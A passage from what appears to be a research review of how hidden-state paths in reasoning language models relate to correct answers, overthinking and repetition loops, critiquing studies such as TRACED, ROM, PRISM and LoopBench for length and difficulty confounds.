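| Fables | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.617 |

Across all four models, TRACED beat the probe in 22 of 24 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. The two exceptions were both on GPQA, with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Even a tie is somewhat interesting, because TRACED uses two numbers per trace and the probe uses thousands. But on MATH with the DeepSeek model, TRACED did hardly better using the whole path than the probe did using only the last state.

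The smaller differences may be unreliable because the test sets may have been small. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect trace, that a method ranks correctly, so a small test set allows only certain values. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the AUROCs of all seven rival methods are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 pairs, for example from five traces of one kind and ten of the other. On MATH, six of the seven are multiples of 1/64, which fits eight traces of each kind. Jiang and colleagues, however, report using 200 test samples per benchmark. If the real sets were as small as the AUROCs suggest, most of the differences for Qwen3-4B could easily be chance. TRACED's own scores on the two benchmarks fit neither pattern, so it may have been tested on different traces from its rivals.

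When only a tenth of the test traces were correct, TRACED's average AUROC for the DeepSeek model fell from 0.806 to 0.742. This drop is hard to explain. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the assumption that correct and incorrect traces are equally common, but a wrong assumption of that kind adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

### Incorrect paths wander more than they stall

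Jiang and colleagues describe incorrect reasoning as stalled and unstable. Their main evidence for the stall is that net displacement grows more slowly with length in incorrect traces than in correct ones. They sampled 16 traces per question from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, grouped them by total length $T$, and plotted each group's average net displacement against $T$ on logarithmic axes. A slope of $\alpha$ on such a plot means that displacement grows as $T^\alpha$. The slope was 0.82 for correct traces and 0.53 for incorrect ones.

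These values are close to the 1 and 0.5 that their theory predicts. The exponent of 0.53 is almost exactly that of a random walk, which keeps drifting into new regions, whereas a path stalled in one region would have an exponent close to zero.

The exponents also come from comparing different traces rather than following one trace as it grows. Longer traces come from different questions and often from different benchmarks, since the plot pools all six. If the benchmarks with longer traces also have larger displacements, the slope rises even though no single path is any straighter. The grouping, as described, puts traces within 10,000 tokens of each length into the same group, on a scale that runs from 200 to 16,000. The 10,000 is probably a misprint for 100, since the groups are supposed to be 200 tokens wide, but taken literally it would put many of the same traces into almost every group.

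Two other observations suggest that incorrect paths move too much rather than too little. Jiang and colleagues write that the moves in incorrect traces have a far larger covariance than those in correct ones, which is why they rescale before subtracting one from the other. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states over segments of 500 tokens and found that incorrect traces generally traveled a greater total distance.

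Stalls also occur in correct reasoning. In the correct mathematical traces that Jiang and colleagues plotted, displacement stayed flat during intermediate calculations and jumped when the model solved part of the problem. On social and narrative questions, it rose smoothly. A flat stretch in a mathematical trace may therefore be ordinary calculation, and a sudden large move may mean that the model has solved part of the problem.

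### How much of the difference is length

The growth exponents imply that TRACED's measure of progress, displacement per token, falls with length in both groups. Dividing displacement by $T$ leaves $T^{-0.18}$ for correct traces, where it grows as $T^{0.82}$, and $T^{-0.47}$ for incorrect ones, where it grows as $T^{0.53}$. A trace ten times as long therefore has 34% less displacement per token if it is correct and 66% less if it is incorrect. If both groups had the same value at 1,000 tokens, a correct trace of 8,000 tokens would score 0.69 times that value, slightly below the 0.72 of an incorrect trace of 2,000 tokens. By this measure, a model that found the right answer early and then checked it for thousands of tokens could easily look like one that was making no progress.

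Jiang and colleagues claim that TRACED works regardless of reasoning length. They grouped questions into three levels by number of steps and found AUROCs of 0.775, 0.748 and 0.766 for the DeepSeek model. However, they counted the steps in the reference solutions, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a standard format, so two traces for the same four-step question can differ by thousands of tokens. None of the appendices compares traces of equal length or reports how well length alone would predict a wrong answer. This is a serious gap because displacement per token alone was a better detector than curvature alone in all 24 comparisons.

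Vilas and colleagues' study has a similar gap. They ran three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and 180 route-planning problems (TSP), with five traces per question. For a path of $N$ segments, with moves $v_n$ between neighboring segments and an overall move $u$ from the first segment to the last, they defined three signals:

$$\text{Net} = \frac{\|u\|}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\|v_n\|, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n\cdot u}{\|v_n\|\,\|u\|}$$

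Each signal was computed at every layer and averaged over the layers. Net change is displacement per segment, cumulative change is path length, and aligned change is the average cosine of the angle between each move and the overall direction. Their mean AUROCs were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. Measures of the model's confidence in its answer did worse, at 0.44 to 0.59. The highest AUROC was 0.947, for the cumulative change of Qwen3-14B on AIME, but the AUROC of net change never exceeded 0.65 on the route-planning problems.

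All three signals depend on length. Cumulative change is a sum, so it grows with every segment, and net change has the weakness already described for displacement per token. Aligned change looks safer because it is an average of angles, but if all the moves have the same length $s$, then

$$\text{Aligned} = \frac{\|u\|^2}{(N-1)\,s\,\|u\|} = \frac{\|u\|}{(N-1)\,s}$$

The directness of a random walk falls from about 0.38 at 4,000 tokens (seven moves between segments) to about 0.18 at 16,000 tokens (31 moves).

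Vilas and colleagues argue that length alone is an unreliable guide, because choosing the shortest of five traces was on average 1.4 points less accurate than a majority vote. But this test only measures how well length picks out the best attempt at a single question. The AUROCs pool traces from all questions, and length could matter much more there. Even within questions, length did well where the signals were strongest. For Qwen3-14B on AIME, choosing the shortest trace raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, while the rules based on the three signals reached 79.4% to 84.1%.

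In a better test from the same study, Vilas and colleagues recomputed net and cumulative change every 500 tokens, using only the text so far. Traces cut at the same point have the same number of segments, so length no longer separates them. The signals still distinguished correct from incorrect traces better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Length therefore doesn't explain all of the difference between correct and incorrect paths, but the early signal is clearly weaker than the one from the whole trace.

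### How much of the difference is difficulty

Hard questions produce more wrong answers, and they may also produce different paths from the first token, so a difference between the paths of correct and incorrect answers may partly reflect difficulty. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, report some of the best early predictions of correctness, and their design shows how large this problem can be. They used 86 questions from MATH500, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest, and sampled three traces per question from each of three Qwen2.5 models. These are small conventional models that were told to think step by step, with a limit of 1,200 tokens.

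Masoomi and colleagues took seven features of the path from one layer: its average position, its spread, its first state, its last state, its average velocity, its average speed, and the variation in its speed. The first five have 15 coordinates each and the last two are single numbers, which makes 77 numbers in total. A simple classifier used them to predict whether the answer would be correct. The table gives its AUROC for different amounts of text. The last row, calculated from the accuracies they report, gives the AUROC of a score based only on whether the question is easy or hard.

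| Information used | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 tokens | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| First 20% of the trace | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Whole trace | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Difficulty label only | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The 7B model was right on 96% of the easy traces and 48% of the hard ones, so easy questions account for 67% of its correct traces and 7% of its incorrect ones. The 0.80 in the last row is 0.5 plus half of that 60-point gap. For the 1.5B model, the easy/hard label alone does better than the classifier does with the first 20% of the trace.

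The classifier could well be detecting question difficulty. Three of its seven features measure position rather than shape, and the state at the first token mostly reflects the question. Masoomi and colleagues also distinguished easy from hard questions with an AUROC of at least 0.91 from the first 20% of the trace, using the *effective dimension*, the number of directions needed to account for a given share of the path's variance. At a 95% share, the average for the 7B model was 155 on easy questions and 285 on hard ones. The effective dimension also partly reflects trace length, because a path of $n$ states cannot vary in more than $n-1$ directions, and a fifth of a 1,200-token trace has only 240 states.

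Comparing several attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues had too few traces to do this, because on most questions the model's three attempts were either all right or all wrong. They wrote a prompt that begins "Overthink this" and tells the model to keep second-guessing itself, but they left it out of the reported results. A comparison using this prompt would have been artificial, but it would have come closer to measuring overthinking than sorting traces by their final answer does.

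Vilas and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They started five traces, stopped each after 2,000 tokens, used a small classifier to pick the most promising one based on the net and cumulative change in its hidden states, and finished only that trace. This was more accurate than a majority vote over all five finished traces in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and it used 49% to 72% fewer tokens. On AIME the gains were only one or two problems out of 30, and the DeepSeek model did slightly worse on GPQA and on the route-planning problems. Still, neither length nor difficulty can easily explain the choice, so this is probably the best evidence that early hidden states distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

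### Paths across a conversation

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, studied a different kind of path, with one point per turn of a conversation. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each user message, before the model replied. Each reasoning trace lies between two of these points, so its shape can't be read directly from the path. The tasks included mathematics and programming problems that a simulated user revealed in parts, and airline and shop customer service from the τ-Bench benchmark. In the customer service tasks, the model could also look up and change records.

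Their "temporal curvature" is the cosine of the angle between one move and the next. It is 1 when the path continues straight and −1 when it reverses, so unlike the curvature in TRACED, it is higher for straighter paths. Failed conversations had a lower average in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.148. Liang and colleagues interpret the lower averages as a sign of more frequent reversals.

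Most medians were negative even for successful conversations, but a negative value does not necessarily mean that the model reversed its reasoning. If the states were drawn independently from the same distribution, the average cosine between consecutive moves would be about −0.5, because the state they share is added in the first move and subtracted in the second. In a random walk, the average would be about 0. A value slightly below zero may only mean that each user message adds content that is gone by the next turn.

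The second measure, the variance slope, tracks whether the states spread out or draw together during a conversation. It was higher for successful conversations in all six combinations, although the difference was not significant for the two airline ones. The states in failed conversations thus contracted into a narrower region, which is closer to a stall than anything in the single-trace studies. But the model also acted differently in failed conversations. In the airline ones, 23.6% of three-turn stretches consisted only of replies to the user, compared with 9.1% in successful airline conversations. The states are likely to change less during these stretches because the model has no new records to read.

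Liang and colleagues are more open about the effect of length than the other groups. They note that failed conversations are longer, and that a longer path is more curved and has more variance whatever the outcome. To correct for this, they take one state per turn and compare turns at the same position in each conversation. This removes differences in how much the model writes per turn, but failed conversations still have more turns. If the spread grows quickly at first and then levels off, a longer conversation will have a lower variance slope simply because it is longer.

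They also used the two measures to trigger extra reasoning at turns where the path suggested failure was close. On τ-Bench, the success rate rose from 24.1% to 39.6% and token use fell by 11.2%. This is a large practical gain, but crediting it to the geometry requires comparing it with the gain from the same amount of extra reasoning at randomly chosen turns. The intervention also responds to any predicted failure, whether the model has dropped a good approach, is repeating a check, or is doing neither.

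## Overthinking: what happens in the hidden states after the correct answer

Testing whether overthinking is a stall requires comparing the reasoning before and after the first correct answer in the same trace.

### What a stall predicts

If overthinking is a stall, the path should make smaller moves after the first correct answer, and stay in a narrower region, than in an equally long stretch before it. For a stretch of $n$ states $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with average position $\bar{z}$, the mean size of a move and the spread are

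$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|, \qquad R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|z_t-\bar{z}\|^2}$$

Both should fall after the answer. A weaker claim is that a classifier can tell the states before the answer from those after it. This can be true without any slowdown, as three invented paths along a line show. All three pass through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before the answer.

| What the path does next | States after the answer | Mean move before and after | Can a classifier separate the two stretches? |
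|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Stalls | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5 | 1 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Starts again | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 1 | No |

The text before the correct answer is sometimes too short to match the length of the text after it. If the answer appears a third of the way through the trace, near the early end of the typical range in *DyCon*, there is only enough earlier text to compare with the first half of what follows. If the answer appears in the first step, there is almost no earlier text to use.

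No study found for this report makes this comparison. The closest is *UPAIR* (2026), which combines the movement of the path with the model's uncertainty about the answer. When the path has stopped moving, the method treats the reasoning as stagnant if the possible answers remain spread out, and the model as ready to finish if the uncertainty is gone. It has no diagnosis for a path that keeps moving after the uncertainty is gone, which is how overthinking without a stall would look.

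### The boundary experiment in ROM

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who described underthinking, tested the weaker claim in *ROM*. To design ROM, a system that cuts redundant reasoning short, they first checked whether the hidden states change at the first correct answer.

The researchers used MATH500 responses written by QwQ-32B. They set the boundary at the end of the first correct solution, as in Chen and colleagues' study, and used GPT-4o to locate it. They then ran the text through a different model, Qwen3-8B, and recorded the hidden states at layer 32, near the top of the network. They took the last 20 tokens before the boundary and the first 20 after it. Of the 62 responses with a boundary, 61 had enough text on both sides, which gave 1,220 tokens from each side.

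A linear probe distinguished the two kinds with 85.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.928 on responses not used in training. It could have done this by detecting a token's position in the response or recognizing typical phrases, so Wang and colleagues ran several controls.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position in the response and response length only | 50.3% |
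| Hidden states after removing what position predicts | 86.4% |
| Hidden states from matched positions | 86.1% |
| Hidden states around a false boundary, copied from another response | 48.5% |
| Single tokens and pairs of tokens only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states after removing what those tokens predict | 84.6% |

The false boundaries are the strongest position control. The 20 tokens before an arbitrary point do not differ consistently from the 20 after it, so something specific happens at the true boundary.

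That might still have little to do with correctness, because a solution ends with a conclusion and a new line of thought follows. The wording control removes only part of this difference, because a token and its neighbor rarely show whether a sentence is concluding or checking, while a hidden state can represent the whole sentence. The remaining 84.6% may therefore include the difference between finishing a solution and starting another.

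Incorrect solutions are a better control because they also end by stating an answer, often in similar phrases. Wang and colleagues applied the same probe to the 20 tokens after each kind of ending. The mean score was 0.80 after a first correct solution and 0.36 after an incorrect one, with an AUROC of 0.89. A probe that responded only to the end of a solution would have given both the same score. But the reasoning after a wrong answer counts as productive and still scored well above zero, so the probe probably responds partly to endings in general.

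A second probe, trained directly on this comparison, reached an AUROC of 0.87, while a classifier based on wording reached 0.54. The data contained 696 correct endings and only 29 incorrect ones. Since the endings came from 284 responses, at least 412 of the correct ones must belong to repeat solutions. In the 11 responses that contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one, the AUROC was 0.85. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this result, but position might, because the failed attempt comes first in all 11 responses and Wang and colleagues applied their position controls only to the original probe.

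The data also cannot show whether the probe detects that an answer is correct or that the model will keep it. In 279 of the 284 responses, the model never changed its answer after first reaching the correct one. Distinguishing the two would require traces in which a model settles on a wrong answer or abandons a right one.

### Separable states and the size of moves

Even if the probe detects correctness, its accuracy doesn't show whether the path slows down, because the probe classifies each state separately. Shuffling the order of the 20 states on each side of the boundary would leave that accuracy unchanged but could change the sizes of the moves between them.

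Wang and colleagues do not report how large the moves were. They also rescaled every state to length 1 before training the probe, which removes any change in the states' length. Their plots show the probe's score rising at the boundary, so the path moves along the probe's direction there, which looks more like a jump than a stall. The path could still stall later, but only after the first 20 tokens of a check, which often takes hundreds.

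The experiment also measured how one model represents another model's overthinking, because Qwen3-8B was processing text that QwQ had generated. Qwen3-8B might have stopped earlier or later if it had generated the solution itself.

### Probes for the correctness of an intermediate answer

In an earlier study, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded states from the models that wrote the traces. They used QwQ-32B and five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", merged the chunks until each contained an answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answers. They then trained a small classifier to predict the grade from the final-layer state at the chunk's last token. In many cases, a linear probe worked as well as more complex classifiers.

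Chunks from MATH problems averaged between 615 and 997 tokens, depending on the model. If redundant checks are about that long, the 20-token window in the ROM experiment covers only the first 2% or 3% of each check.

The table gives the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
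|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The signal is clear in mathematics but weak in logic, where even a probe trained on logic questions reaches only 0.67. A probe trained on logic ranks mathematical answers fairly well but is poorly calibrated on them, meaning its scores no longer match the actual share of correct answers. Difficulty may again explain part of the result, because the study does not compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

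Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that the signal appears before the answer does. For the same Llama model on MATH, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with about 65% accuracy from states a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at its best, near the end. About 77% of the answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well as the probe at its best. The researchers gave extra weight to the rarer, incorrect answers when training the probe, which tends to lower its raw accuracy. The probe's AUROC is better evidence because it does not depend on the share of correct answers, and it also rose toward the end of the chunk.

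To test whether the model makes full use of this signal, they stopped each trace at the first answer whose score passed a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to five points less accurate for the same number of tokens. The *ROM* study later ran the published probes on DeepSeek's 32B model. On average across five benchmarks, the probes saved 12% of the tokens and left accuracy about the same. On 100 MATH500 problems, they saved 28%, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.7%, which is well within the margin of error.

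### Why a model might continue anyway

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. A probe can show that models encode correctness, but not that they fail to use it. The probe learns from thousands of graded answers which combination of hidden-state coordinates goes with a correct answer, but the model's choice of the next token may hardly depend on that combination. The information would then be in the hidden states but have little effect on when the model stops.

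The model might also use the information and still continue reasoning. When a well-calibrated probe gives a score of 0.9, about one in ten such answers is wrong. If only correctness is rewarded, even a small chance of catching an error makes another check worthwhile. The early-exit test shows that these checks brought no net gain in accuracy on MATH, but the researchers could tell this only after grading the answers.

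Research covered in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* suggests two more explanations. The first is that models tend to overthink when their deliberate reasoning contradicts an initial guess. The second is that they check answers out of habit. Checks during reasoning mostly confirm the answer the model already has, yet training on traces that contain them makes the model's first attempts more accurate. A model trained this way may learn to check an answer regardless of how likely it is to be right. The survey also describes models that discard a correct answer supplied to them and resume reasoning, which is easier to explain by habit than by doubt about their own calculations.

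Habit is a particularly plausible explanation for five of the six models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied, because DeepSeek trained those five to imitate R1's traces, including the checks. To find out whether the correctness signal affects stopping, researchers would have to alter it while the model is writing, not just read it with a probe.

### Regions for steps and for the end of a trace

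A model might also continue because its hidden state has not reached the region from which it normally ends a trace. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that such a region exists. They studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the Instruct model and the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. They prompted the models to number their steps and put a marker before the final answer, then recorded the hidden state just before each step label and the answer marker.

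Linear probes could separate the hidden states of each step from those of all other steps, and could do the same for the states before the answer marker. The probes also worked on responses without a prescribed format, with accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93, compared with 0.59 for probes trained on shuffled labels. This matters because the model has to track the step number to write the next label in a numbered response, which could by itself make the states separable.

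Sun and colleagues write that reasoning training speeds up convergence toward the region tied to ending. They mean that the region becomes separable at a shallower layer of the network, not that the path reaches it in fewer steps. At layer 0, a probe could identify the region with over 99% accuracy in the R1 version, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in Instruct. A state at that layer reflects little except the current token, so the result may only mean that the R1 version usually writes the same token before the marker.

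They also measured the distances between steps in the Instruct model on GSM8K, grouping the traces by whether the final answer was correct.

| Move | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The first moves are almost identical in correct and incorrect traces, but the final move is 12% shorter in the incorrect ones. All these traces reached the answer marker, so the incorrect ones may have started the final move closer to the ending region rather than fallen short of it.

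The column for correct traces matters more for overthinking. Its moves shrink by half between the start and the last step, even though these solutions are short and leave little room for redundant checking. To establish a stall caused by overthinking, the moves after the first correct answer would therefore have to be smaller than those of sound reasoning at a similar stage, not only smaller than the moves before them.

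Features of the late steps predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers, compared with 0.63 for early steps. Balancing the groups by length hardly changed the result, so length does not explain it. But a predictor using only the state before the answer marker reached 0.81, so the path added only 0.02. The prediction also depended heavily on the format. A predictor trained on numbered GSM8K solutions fell from 0.87 to 0.60 on free-form ones.

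### Verification in failed traces

*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes verification as a state that failed traces enter easily and tend to stay in. These states are kinds of text, not regions of hidden states. A language model labeled each paragraph of a trace as setup, computation, verification or final answer, and the researchers counted how often one kind followed another. They tested four reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks.

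Across all traces, 43.8% of verification steps led to another verification step and 32.0% led back to computation. Compared with correct traces, incorrect traces moved from computation to verification more often (by 4.1 percentage points), stayed in verification more often (by 4.5 points), and returned from verification to computation less often (by 5.9 points).

These differences are too small to call verification a trap. If each step depends only on the one before and the chance of staying in verification is $p$, a run of verification lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average. With $p = 0.42$ for correct traces and $0.465$ for incorrect ones, values that match the reported gap, the runs average 1.7 and 1.9 steps.

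Chang and colleagues then divided the failures at 100 steps and interpreted the long ones as overthinking. At the median, long failures first stated an answer 28% of the way through and entered the answer stage eight times, compared with 58% and three times for short failures. Longer traces have more room for repeated answers, so part of the difference in counts is expected from length alone. Short failures were also slightly more likely than long ones to stay in verification, whereas we would expect the opposite if getting stuck there made traces long. Because all these traces failed, many may never have contained a correct answer, and the length of those traces would not be overthinking as defined here.

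PRISM analyzes hidden states, but it follows them from layer to layer within a step instead of along the trace. For one model on GPQA, verification steps occupied a different area from the other three kinds of step in a two-dimensional projection. If this holds more widely, a long series of checks would keep the path within a limited region because the model is doing one kind of work. The spread after the first correct answer would then be smaller even if the path moved as fast as before.

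### Three readings of a redundant check

A redundant check could be a stall, a second pass through regions the path has already visited, or a failure to enter the ending region, and each possibility leads to different predictions.

| Reading | Size of moves | Which earlier states are closest | Position relative to the ending region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Smaller than before | The most recent ones | Roughly constant |
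| Second pass | About the same | Those of the first derivation, in a similar order | Approaches it again near the next answer |
| Failure to enter the ending region | No prediction | No prediction | Outside it at the first correct answer |

A pure stall seems least likely. The path changes at the boundary, and almost a third of verification steps lead back to computation. Caldarella and colleagues also found that models often lose a correct answer as they continue, which would be surprising if the hidden states had stopped changing. Individual stretches could still stall, since even a small move can change an answer.

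The idea of a second pass fits checks that repeat the original derivation. The detector that Wang and colleagues built for ROM provides some indirect evidence. It has to classify every token in a trace, not only those near the boundary. It reached 96.1% accuracy on its training data with a component that keeps a memory of earlier states, but only 62.5% when a linear classifier replaced that component. The clear separation near the boundary apparently does not extend to the rest of the trace, as we would expect if later states resemble those of the first derivation. However, the researchers had added rearranged solutions to the training data, so the same text could count as productive in one example and redundant in another. This alone would make a linear classifier less accurate.

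The third reading explains why the trace continues, and it is compatible with either of the others. Sun and colleagues found the ending region in traces that were about to end, so their result doesn't show where the hidden state is when a model states a correct answer and then continues. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the last states before real endings and applying it to every intermediate answer. Low scores at the first correct answer would mean that the path had not yet reached the ending region, while high scores would mean that it had and that the model went on to check its answer anyway.

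## Loops: when a return to earlier states helps and when it traps the model

If a redundant check repeats the original derivation, the hidden-state path should return to states it has already visited. The path also returns to earlier states during sound reasoning, as in thought 4 of the invented trace. Detecting failures from returns therefore requires a way to tell useful returns from those that trap the model.

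### Reasoning graphs

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) converted each path into a reasoning graph, whose nodes are clusters of hidden states, so that returns could be counted. They split each trace at line breaks and averaged the hidden states within each step, usually at a layer 90% of the way through the network. They pooled the averages from all questions and sorted them into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. An arrow joins each step's cluster to the next step's cluster. Some clusters were easy to interpret, such as one of multiplications, one of additions and one of sentences with "wait".

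A graph has a *cycle* if the trace leaves a cluster and later returns to it. Immediate repeats do not count. The *cycle count* is the number of returns to the most revisited cluster. Minegishi and colleagues compute the shortest route between every pair of connected clusters, using the distances between cluster centers, and define the *diameter* as the longest of these routes.

Suppose the six thoughts of the invented trace fall into clusters A, B, C, A, A and D. The graph has one cycle, created by the sound return to A in thought 4. Thought 5, a redundant check, stays in A and adds no cycle. The cycle count can therefore include a useful return but omit the overthinking that follows it.

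The main comparison was between DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning model had about five cycles per sample, more than the base model, and a larger diameter. Cycles were also more common on harder benchmarks, increasing from GSM8K to MATH500 to AIME 2024. Among reasoning models of four sizes, the largest had the highest accuracy on AIME as well as the highest cycle count and the largest diameter, so revisits by themselves don't indicate failure.

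Contrary to the trend, every AIME graph from the 14B model contained a cycle, but not quite every graph from the more accurate 32B model did. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the 14B model's tendency to switch between languages and repeat itself. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single graph changes the share by 3.3 percentage points.

The paper also suggests that redundant cycles explain overthinking and that large diameters may account for underthinking, but it tests neither idea. Because it also credits cycles and large diameters with improving accuracy, the measures would need a way to distinguish helpful cycles from harmful ones.

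### How many cycles chance produces

Longer traces have more opportunities to revisit a cluster. If each of $n$ steps falls into one of 200 equally likely clusters at random, the chance of at least one repeat is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{200}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{n-1}{200}\right)$$

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, with clusters in place of birthdays.

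| Steps in the trace | Chance of any repeat | Chance of a repeat that is not immediate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 63% | 58% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A random trace of 50 steps almost always contains a cycle, while one of ten steps usually does not. Real traces visit some clusters more often than others, which makes repeats even more likely. Reasoning models write much longer traces than base models, and they write more on harder problems, so length alone would produce both reported differences in how often cycles occur.

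The average of five returns to a single cluster is harder to explain this way. A random 50-step trace over 200 clusters typically returns to its most visited cluster only once or twice. But the 200 clusters cover every question in the benchmark, and a trace about one question probably uses only some of them. If a trace used 20 equally likely clusters, 50 random steps would produce about five returns to the most visited one.

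Minegishi and colleagues do not control for trace length, which they could do by comparing windows with the same number of steps. They repeated the GSM8K comparison with 50 and 100 clusters, and the reasoning model still had more cycles, but changing the number of clusters does not make the traces equally long.

Similarly, a larger diameter may just mean that the model wrote more. In a trace that never revisits a cluster, the only route from the first cluster to the last passes through all the others, so the diameter equals the total length of the path.

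The cycle count also ignores the order of the steps, except that it leaves out immediate repeats. It therefore cannot distinguish a path that repeats the sequence A, B, C from one that visits the same clusters in a different order each time. It is also zero when a model writes the same sentence forever, because every repeat is immediate.

### Loops that do not end

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops in the stricter sense, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for roots. The others are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning on a grid, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The instructions are to write out every step.

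A *numerical loop* repeats a string of digits for more than 500 tokens, and a *statement loop* repeats one or more sentences. The table gives the share of responses with each kind. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Either kind on AIME 2025 |
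|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 6.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Conventional | 24.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | Reasoning, closed | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

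Numerical loops affect all types of model, while statement loops mostly affect open reasoning models. On AIME 2025, no model in the full comparison looped on more than three of the 30 problems.

Some LoopBench problems are flawed. One published example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would be marked as looping for giving it. Another asks for a path through a grid that avoids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of three, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes the sum by one, so no path can get past a sum of three to reach the goal. A third asks for an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi solution in 6,764 moves, when the minimum is 262,143. Some statement loops may therefore come from a model searching for a solution that doesn't exist,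 and the rates are weak evidence of how often models loop on ordinary problems.

### The hidden states inside a loop

In a long verbatim loop, the hidden-state path retraces itself almost exactly. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same token, such as the "But" that opens a repeated paragraph, from one repetition to the next. In DeepSeek's 14B model, the cosine similarity between these states rose quickly toward 1, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. The model also came to assign nearly all the probability to a single next token at each step.

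Duan and colleagues call this a state collapse, but the states still change from token to token within each repetition. Only the differences between repetitions disappear. Averaging the states over each sentence can hide the changes within a repetition. If the model repeats a single sentence, all the averages are nearly the same, so the path appears to have stopped moving.

They also trained classifiers to distinguish the states in loops from those in normal reasoning. For DeepSeek's 14B model and Qwen3-8B, both a linear classifier and a more complex one were at least 99.1% accurate. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a simple search for repeated strings would also find these loops. The states within a loop are also almost identical, so the test would be too easy if states from the same loop appeared in both the training and test data.

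### Cycling before the text repeats

A model's hidden states may begin to cycle before its wording does. Duan and colleagues built reasoning graphs for traces that ended in statement loops, representing each sentence as a point and grouping the points into 200 clusters. In the plotted examples, which came from two models, the path began to alternate among a few clusters before the sentences repeated verbatim.

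These are individual cases, and the study does not report how often such cycling occurs in traces that recover. The clusters also seem to group sentences partly by their role. One contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". A return to this cluster means the model has expressed doubt again, but it could be considering a new idea each time.

The early-warning system provides a broader test. It uses the linear classifier to give each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher when its average hidden state looks more like a loop. A cumulative sum then tracks whether the scores stay high:

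$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The reference value $r$ is the average score in traces without loops. With $r = 0.2$, a single score of 1 raises the sum from 0 to 0.8, and a score of −1 in the next sentence returns it to 0. Five scores of 1 in a row raise it to 4. The system warns when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences, usually three to five.

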